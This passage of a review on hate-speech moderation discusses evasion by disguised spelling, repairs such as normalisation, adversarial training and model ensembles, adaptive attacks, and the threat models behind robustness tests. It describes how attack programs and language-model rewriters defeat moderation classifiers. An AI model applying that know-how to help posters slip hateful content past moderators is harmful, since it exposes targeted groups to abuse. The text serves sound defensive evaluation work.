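How much an evader gains by posting hateful text as an image is still unknown. Measuring this would require submitting the same hateful sentences to the same moderator as both text and images. Qu and colleagues came closest with their plain images, but they didn't submit the 23 terms as typed text. Most of those images also showed a term on its own, which a moderator may treat differently from a sentence that uses the term to attack someone.

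## Whether repairs hold against attacks they were not built for

*Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) reports that altering text lowered the accuracy of existing detectors, including Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, by 10 to 45 percentage points. When developers learn that posters can evade a moderator, they usually change the moderator and test it again, but a better score on the same alterations doesn't show whether the repair works on others. The main repairs are cleaning up the text before the model reads it, training the model on altered posts, and combining several models.

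### Cleaning up the text

Normalisation means converting unusual text to a standard form. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a normaliser built mainly at Meta that uses fixed rules. If a word has too many punctuation marks inside it, the program replaces them with spaces and joins the single letters that remain. It uses a lookup table to convert look-alike characters to ordinary letters. To restore words that users have censored themselves, it compares each word's first letter, last letter and length with a list of abusive terms.

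A spelling corrector replaces an unfamiliar word with a similar one that it knows. Suppose our imaginary platform removes punctuation inside words and then changes any word that is one letter away from "turnips" to "turnips":

| Post | Punctuation removed | Spelling corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All cyclists are turn-yps | All cyclists are turnyps | All cyclists are turnips |
| Cyclists should tuck in their turn-ups | Cyclists should tuck in their turnups | Cyclists should tuck in their turnips |

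The first post is a disguised insult, which the moderator can now catch. The second is advice about trouser cuffs, which the British call turn-ups, but the rule has changed that legitimate word into the forbidden one. The platform could make an exception for "turnups", but then anyone who discovered it could write "All cyclists are turnups".

Bitton and colleagues tested their normaliser with five classifiers from Vidgen and colleagues' rounds of retraining. A program disguised the test posts in nine ways, and the normaliser's rules covered five of them. Invisible characters reduced the classifiers' average accuracy on HateCheck to below 15%, and the normaliser raised it by up to 49 percentage points. Among the covered disguises, inserted punctuation showed the smallest gain, at 6 points. The normaliser made little difference on the other four disguises, which included typing errors and words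 run together.

The HateCheck results probably can't show whether the normaliser caused false alarms, because the researchers seem to have left out the harmless cases. They used 2,563 cases, exactly the number of hateful cases in the suite. They also used Vidgen and colleagues' test entries, which include harmless sentences, and the normaliser didn't lower overall performance on the unaltered text of those entries.

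### Training on altered posts

Gröndahl and colleagues' classifiers recovered most of their lost F1 when retrained on altered posts, but such training can also teach a model that odd spelling is itself a sign of hate. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by training it further on only ten disguised examples. Its detection rate on two kinds of disguise rose from under 60% to over 98%, but the share of normal posts it wrongly flagged rose from 2% to over 30%.

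Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 posts are toxic and all of them are disguised. At those rates, the fine-tuned model would catch about 380 more toxic posts and wrongly flag about 28,000 more harmless ones. Native speakers who checked the model found that it still didn't understand the disguised text. All the altered posts in the researchers' dataset are toxic, so the ten examples may only have taught the model to answer "toxic" more often.

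Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, examined what a model learns from training on a test suite. They trained BERT on one of two sets of labelled tweets, fine-tuned it on part of HateCheck, and tested it on held-out material. HateCheck's functional tests fall into 11 classes, one of which contains the spelling tests.

| Test material | Effect of fine-tuning on HateCheck |
|---|---|
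| A random selection of HateCheck cases | Accuracy rose |
| Cases about a group left out of fine-tuning | Accuracy rose |
| A functional test left out of fine-tuning | Accuracy rose, but by less than for groups |
| A whole class of tests left out of fine-tuning | No significant change in accuracy |
| Ordinary tweets | Macro-F1 fell |

The gains are largest where the new cases most resemble the old ones. A model that has trained on "I hate [group]" for six groups needs to learn very little to recognise the same sentence about a seventh. Even a model tested on swapped letters had already trained on missing letters and added spaces, also in hateful sentences. Holding out a whole class comes closest to testing a new ability, and fine-tuning didn't help there. (The paper's abstract describes a decrease for held-out classes, but it wasn't statistically significant.)

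The fall in performance on ordinary tweets was significant for both tweet datasets. A developer who fine-tuned BERT this way and published only its new HateCheck score would report an improvement even though the model had become worse at its main task. BERT seems to have learned the HateCheck cases more than how to detect hate. Some of the loss may be due to forgetting, since BERT was trained on HateCheck last, and mixing the tweets and HateCheck cases during training might have reduced it.

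Fine-tuning on HateCheck cut the probability of "not hateful" that the model gave one tweet, a request for a scholarship written with spaces between the letters, from 98% to 1%. HateCheck's misspelt sentences are all hateful, so the model had apparently learned to treat spaced-out letters as a sign of hate. Fine-tuning also corrected some mistakes, including a missed tweet with a misspelt slur. Luz de Araujo and Roth picked these tweets because the model's predictions had changed so much, so they don't show how often either kind of change happens. Adding harmless misspelt sentences to the training data might prevent the false alarms.

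### Combining several models

If a moderator uses several models, a disguise has to fool enough of them to change the overall verdict. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes. In a framework published in December 2025, Chai and colleagues combined five models and added both rewording and training on altered posts. Their system handles each post in three steps:

1. An open Llama model writes several rewordings of the post that are meant to keep its meaning.
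2. BERT and four related models each score the original post and every rewording.
3. The system takes a weighted average of all the scores and flags the post if the average is above a threshold.

Suppose one model scores "All cyclists are tunrips" at 0.30, but scores the rewordings "Every cyclist is a turnip" and "People who cycle are turnips" at 0.90 and 0.84. The plain average is 0.68, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the post. Chai and colleagues use a weighted average, and first set the weights by treating disagreement as a sign of error. They give less weight to a model whose scores vary widely between rewordings, and to a rewording on which the models disagree. A small neural network then adjusts the weights using labelled posts.

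For the plain average of one model's scores, the researchers derive a lower limit on the probability of a correct verdict:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1) × δ²]

Here N is the number of rewordings, σ² is the variance of the scores, and δ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, nine rewordings guarantee a correct verdict at least 90% of the time. But the formula assumes that the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold and that errors on different rewordings are unrelated. If Llama doesn't detect that "kettles" means cyclists, it will reword "Too many kettles in town this week" as several harmless sentences about kettles, and more rewordings won't help.

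Chai and colleagues tested the framework on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. Their main tables cover the rumour dataset, so the figures below don't measure hate speech detection. The first table gives the success rates of four attacks. TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler, TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of a text, and ExplainDrive identifies the most important words and alters them in several ways.

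| System | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without repairs | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT trained on altered posts | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| BERT with rewordings | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Five models with rewordings | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the full system on posts altered by the first three attacks and kept ExplainDrive for testing:

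| Full system | Three attacks used in training | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the attack | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| Attack success rate | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| Attack success rate without training on altered posts | 13.6% | 16.8% |

Training lowered the success rate of ExplainDrive, the unseen attack, by about as much as it lowered that of the attacks used in training. This is encouraging, but ExplainDrive is similar to DeepWordBug and TFAdjusted, which also find and alter important words. Combining models made a bigger difference than training. When the researchers used only one of the five models, ExplainDrive succeeded 23% to 32% of the time.

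These results don't include accuracy before the attacks, but the paper defines accuracy after an attack as accuracy before it multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. Dividing 85.6% by 89.4% therefore gives about 96% for the full system on unaltered posts, and the ExplainDrive figures give nearly the same result. This estimate is valid only if the attacks altered exactly the posts that the full system had already classified correctly, which is doubtful given how the researchers seem to have prepared the test.

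Chai and colleagues say they assume attackers know the details of the detector. But in the second experiment, they describe making one set of altered posts and testing every system on it. An attacker who knew about the repairs would instead run a new search against the full system, and could target the rewording step. The paper doesn't describe such an attack. The figures for the unseen attack therefore show how well the repairs work against an attack designed for other systems.

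### Attacks by someone who knows the repair

Testing a defence against someone who knows it became established practice in image recognition after many published defences failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from one machine learning conference. Seven left the model's gradients missing or misleading. Attack programs used gradients to decide how to change an image, so they failed against these defences even though the model could still be fooled. Athalye and colleagues redesigned the attacks and defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

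One of these defences processed each image before classifying it, much as a normaliser processes text. Its developers reported accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 0%, partly by calculating the gradients as if the processing left the image unchanged.

They define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, by someone who uses their knowledge of how it works. An adaptive evader instead learns from the moderator's verdicts and may know nothing about the repair.

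Even a test meant to be adaptive can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences, although the developers of almost all of them had already tested them with adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks, because no single approach would have defeated all 13 defences. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their results don't show what share of all defences would fail.

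The two studies' method of testing can be used for moderation, but their results are not evidence about it. An image attack can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, while a poster has to choose words that readers will understand.

Bitton and colleagues came closest to using this method on hate speech. They asked members of a cybersecurity team to write disguised hateful posts. In the first half of the session, the team used tricks they had seen online. In the second half, they had the normaliser's code and tried to get past it. On the 98 posts they wrote, the five classifiers averaged 39.5% without the normaliser and 41.3% with it, a gain of less than two posts.

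The researchers say the normaliser provides "sufficient robustness gains" against such people, which is hard to accept given this result. They attribute the small gain to the many posts containing typing errors or keyboard symbols used as letters, which the rules didn't cover. The published averages combine both halves of the session, so they don't show how much the team gained from reading the code.

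Athalye and colleagues also recommend counting every item on which at least one attack succeeds, not just those on which the best overall attack succeeds. By that measure, the four attacks in Chai and colleagues' first table would succeed against the five models with rewordings on 19.7% to 62% of posts, depending on how much the attacks succeed on the same posts.

### What to report about a repair

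Developers should publish at least these five results, each measured before and after the repair. The examples are for the rule that corrects words one letter away from "turnips".

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall and precision on unaltered posts | Whether the moderator still catches "All cyclists are turnips" |
| Share of harmless posts flagged, including oddly spelled ones | Advice about turn-ups |
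| Recall on the disguises that the repair was built for | "turnyps" |
| Recall on disguises that the developers didn't use | "t u r n i p s" |
| Recall against people who know the repair | "turnups" used as an insult, if the platform has made an exception for it |

The oddly spelled harmless posts matter because ordinary ones may contain too few unusual spellings to reveal the damage. In the three recall tests on disguised posts, developers should set the old and new versions to flag the same share of harmless posts, as in a fair comparison of OpenAI's older and newer models. If developers change the repair after the final test, they have to design a new attack for the new version.

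## What a realistic threat model should specify

A fix that stops one kind of poster may do nothing against another, so a test result is hard to interpret unless the tester says which kind the test imitates. HateBench's attacker could submit hundreds of versions of a text and read a score after each one. Someone posting insults from an ordinary account sees only whether the posts stay up, and may lose the account. A threat model should state what the evader wants, knows and can observe, and what limits their attempts.

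### Attackers in research papers and on real systems

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined the threat models behind more than fifty papers, mostly on defending image classifiers. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers must keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing example. Real evaders often make large, obvious changes. For instance, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright software, and their viewers tolerate the changes.

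An unrealistic threat model can make a weak system look strong. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of the time against small changes to images of handwritten digits. They altered only the background of each image, but by as much as they liked. The digits stayed readable, but the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the model.

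They also describe an attack in which the attacker alters nothing and submits ordinary items until the system gets one wrong. On our imaginary platform, someone who simply wants to insult cyclists could post 20 different insults, and if the moderator's recall is 85%, about three will stay up. A repair that lowers recall on unaltered posts makes this attack easier.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that attackers use the methods in research papers. They found no such case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They then studied web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector unsure in July 2022. (Phishing pages imitate real sites to steal passwords.) Attackers had designed 100 of the uncertain pages to evade the detector, using simple tricks such as cropping, masking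 or blurring images. The researchers' slides give the total number of uncertain pages as about 9,000, but the US standards agency NIST's guide *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives 4,600.

This sample can't show that attackers never use more sophisticated methods. The detector would have confidently labeled a page "harmless" if the attack had completely fooled it, so that page wouldn't be among the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their slides that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

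Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence on the effort and money that attacks take is more useful for testing moderation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. This suggests that an attack with few queries can still take a lot of human effort, although submitting last doesn't prove that the winners worked longer. The researchers also found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

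### The case for testing the worst case

Unrealistically powerful attackers can still be useful in a test, because they may find faults before posters do. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy as one with them, but would pick possible changes at random and keep the best. If so, a gradient attack finds sooner what trial and error would eventually find.

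The claim about real attackers may also become outdated. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, still relies on it, partly because outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query such software. But anyone can query a platform's moderator by posting. Language models have also made it easier for people without technical knowledge to search for ways to disguise hate speech. In EvoHarmBench, 12 rounds of rewriting roughly doubled the miss rate, and the strategies were written instructions that a person could give to any compliant model.

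But a worst-case test can't show how often posters will exploit a fault. It also finds the worst case only among the changes it allows. The digit classifier, for example, withstood small changes but failed against large ones. A platform therefore needs worst-case tests to find faults and realistic tests to decide which to fix first. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common.

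### Nine choices to state

NIST's taxonomy is a good source of standard terms. The March 2025 edition, which NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still list, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also distinguishes attackers who see a model's scores from those who see only its decisions.

These categories leave out several things that matter in moderation, such as who reads the post and what happens to someone whose post is blocked. Vassilev and colleagues also describe fewer than 1,000 queries as a relatively small number. That is reasonable for a commercial service that anyone can query, but few people could make 1,000 failed posts on a social network. For hate speech moderation, a tester should state at least these nine choices:

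| Choice | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Whether the evader must publish a particular message or will settle for any hateful one | "All cyclists are turnips" |
| Audience | Who has to understand the post | Members of one forum |
| Knowledge | What the evader knows about the model, the policy and any repairs | Only the published rules |
| Feedback | Whether the evader sees a score, a removal, reduced reach or nothing, and after how long | A removal notice after an hour |
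| Attempts | How many versions of each message the evader may try | Ten |
| Sanctions | What a blocked attempt costs | Suspension after three blocked posts |
| Sharing | Whether evaders can copy wording that worked for others | Forum members share spellings |
| Medium | Whether the evader can switch to images, audio or video | Screenshots allowed |
| Updates | How often the platform changes its moderator | Weekly |

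A threat model should specify the attacker's aim. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who must preserve particular content from those who need only some content of the right kind, such as a troll who wants to get anything objectionable onto a social network. The annotators in Vidgen and colleagues' study could write any hateful sentence, while EvoHarmBench's rewrites had to keep the meaning of a given post. The two studies' success rates would therefore not be comparable even if the moderators had been the same.

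A threat model should specify the poster's intended audience, because that affects which disguises will work. Members of the forum that invented the code word "kettles" will work out what a disguised message means. But someone harassing a particular cyclist needs the victim to understand, so a private code is useless.

A threat model should specify how quickly a poster gets feedback as well as the type of feedback, because a delay can matter as much as the type. In Facebook's spam detection system, which Apruzzese and colleagues use as a case study, Facebook designed the early layers to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and the final response isn't immediate. If a moderator took six hours to respond to each version of a post, 12 rounds of rewriting would take three days.

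A threat model's assumptions about attempts, sanctions and sharing affect one another. Suppose each version of a message has an independent 5% chance of staying up, and the platform suspends an account after three blocked posts. Someone with one account could make three attempts and would get a given message through about 14% of the time. With ten accounts, they could make 30 attempts and would succeed about 79% of the time. Sharing reduces the average number of attempts needed. If one person needs 20 attempts to find a spelling that works and 200 others copy it successfully, the group averages about 1.1 attempts per successful post.

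A threat model should specify which methods of evasion it covers, because a poster may not need to fool the model. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign is easier than altering it so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. Similarly, a poster could move to a part of the platform that the moderator doesn't check. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also notes that attackers have methods other than altering a model's inputs.

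A threat model should specify how often the platform updates its moderator. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier work on realistic attacks for ignoring that models in use keep changing. A disguise that takes five days to find is of little use if the platform retrains its moderator every week, but very useful if it retrains once a year. A test against a frozen model can't show this difference, or whether an update makes the moderator miss a disguise it used to catch.

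### Four posters and a test for each

Testers don't need a separate threat model for every user. These four cover most of the behaviour that a text moderator will face:

| Poster | What the poster does | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain poster | Writes "All cyclists are turnips" and gives up if the platform removes it | A labelled random sample of posts |
| Copier | Writes "turnipz" because other people do | A fixed set of disguises recently collected from the platform |
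| Reviser | Rewrites a blocked post by hand | People rewriting posts with the platform's real feedback and penalties |
| Automator | Uses a program or language model to produce and test versions | Attack programs and repeated rewriting against the whole system |

A static test suits copiers because their wording doesn't depend on the moderator's latest verdict. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the defender has a big advantage when the attacker moves first, because the defender can collect examples and train on them. Revisers and automators respond to the moderator, so testers can't tell from their old posts what they would write next. The static test also needs regular updates, because copiers will adopt whatever revisers and automators discover. Functional tests can be used alongside it to find out which kind of disguise causes the misses.

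A language model can stand in for a person who revises posts to get past moderation, provided it gets no more feedback than that person would. Testers should still compare some of its rewrites with ones that people write. If a test gives the model a score or a reason for each verdict, it represents a poster who automates revisions and has special access to the moderation system.

Automators can also differ greatly in resources. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes well-funded attackers with skilled full-time staff, hijacked accounts and global networks of infected computers. Those attackers were spammers, fraudsters and phishers, and people posting hate may rarely have such resources. A tester should therefore start with an automator who has a few accounts and an ordinary language model, and then test how much more accounts and computing power help.

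Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking that a more capable attacker never does worse than a less capable one, since it can always use the weaker attacker's method. EvoHarmBench's experiment with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter fails this check, because fewer posts got through after rewriting than before.

### Combining the results

Once testers have a recall figure for each kind of poster, they can estimate overall recall by weighting each figure by that kind's share of hateful messages. The table combines revisers and automators as "adaptive". All the figures, including the shares, are invented.

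| Type of message | Recall | Share, little evasion | Share, more evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.85 | 70% | 40% |
| Copied disguise | 0.60 | 20% | 40% |
| Adaptive | 0.20 | 10% | 20% |
| **Overall recall** | | **0.735** | **0.62** |

For the first mix, overall recall is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.735. The moderator is the same in both columns, and its recall on a clean benchmark would be about 0.85.

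The recall calculation has to count messages that people set out to publish, not posts. If an evader's first four versions of an insult are blocked and the fifth stays up, the moderator has caught 80% of the posts but has failed to stop the message. A platform that counts posts could report higher recall as evaders become more persistent, because every blocked attempt adds another catch.

Several kinds of observation could replace the invented shares:

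- Annotators could label a random sample of hateful posts for visible disguises, although they would miss unfamiliar codes and couldn't always tell copied wording from new wording.
- A platform could check what each account posts in the hours after a removal, and group similar versions into one message.
- Many accounts posting slightly different versions of the same text would suggest automation.
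- A randomised trial could show how often people disguise their wording after a block, as the Twitter and OpenWeb trials did for warnings.

The shares also depend on the moderator. Suppose developers raise recall on plain messages from 0.85 to 0.95, and enough people respond by disguising their wording to change the mix from 70/20/10 to 40/40/20. Overall recall then falls from 0.735 to 0.66, even though the moderator's score on a clean benchmark has risen. Such a large change in behaviour may be unlikely, but a platform that keeps using last year's shares wouldn't notice it.

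Even without good estimates of the shares, developers can calculate how common evasion must be to justify a repair. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce this type of calculation for image classifiers. One defence that reduced ordinary accuracy was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. With just plain and adaptive messages, the formula for recall is:

break-even share = loss on plain messages / (loss on plain messages + gain on adaptive messages)

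If a repair lowers recall on plain messages from 0.85 to 0.83 and raises it on adaptive ones from 0.20 to 0.40, the break-even share of adaptive messages is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%. Above that share, the repair raises overall recall. The platform would still have to consider any extra false alarms.

### What to report

Suppose testers acting as revisers try to publish 200 hateful messages, with up to ten attempts at each. The moderator has 150 messages blocked after one attempt, 110 after three and 70 after ten, so its recall is 75%, 55% or 35%. Reporting all three figures lets a platform choose the one that best matches its penalties.

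**Human-checked meaning.** Testers should then show the 130 successful versions, without the originals, to people who resemble the intended readers. If these people find only 104 hateful, recall after ten attempts is 48%, because the moderator was right to leave the other 26 up. The figures for one and three attempts need the same correction.

**Resources per success.** If the testers worked for 52 hours and lost 26 accounts, each of the 104 real successes took, on average, half an hour of work and a quarter of an account. The total has to include time spent on failures. For automated attacks, it should also include the computing done on the attacker's own machines. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) say in *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks, that researchers should take this computing into account when they assess success.

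To measure false positives, the same testers could write harmless posts using the same spellings and slang. If the moderator blocks 150 of 1,000 such posts, its false-positive rate on this kind of writing is 15%.

Testers can measure transfer by submitting the 104 successful versions and the original messages to other moderators. The difference between the two miss rates shows how much the disguises help against those moderators. Disguises that transfer well are more valuable to evaders, who can use them on several platforms without searching for new ones.

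A realistic threat model should specify how to measure the time until a fix is evaded. When the developers release a fix, the testers start again and record how long they take to return to their earlier success rate. If this takes them another 52 hours, the fix has made evasion more work but hasn't stopped it. Apruzzese and colleagues say the purpose of a defence is to increase the resources an attacker needs, since any attack will succeed with enough of them.

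A single overall score would hide these differences. Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating a defence's accuracy and robustness together, because one defence may be more accurate and another more robust. The choice between two such moderators then depends on the platform's mix of posters and how harmful the platform considers a wrongful removal.

### Error rates under the EU's Digital Services Act

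Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms, other than small ones, to publish a report at least once a year on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report every six months and to give accuracy figures for each official EU language. The breakdown by language is useful because an automated moderator can be much less accurate in one language than in another.

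The Act doesn't give a formula for the error rate, and the result depends heavily on which errors a platform counts. Suppose a platform automatically removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly, and restores those 500 after appeals. If it divides restored posts by removed posts, its error rate is 5%. Now suppose evasion lowers its recall from 0.735 to 0.62, so that it removes about 8,000 hateful posts instead of 9,500, while it still wrongly removes and restores 500 harmless ones. The error rate rises only to 5.9%, although the platform misses about 43% more hateful posts.

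To show that change, a platform would have to report recall both on a random sample and after several attempts at evasion. Publishing these totals wouldn't show posters which disguises work. The Act also requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year, so auditors could check the test messages and the successful disguises in confidence.
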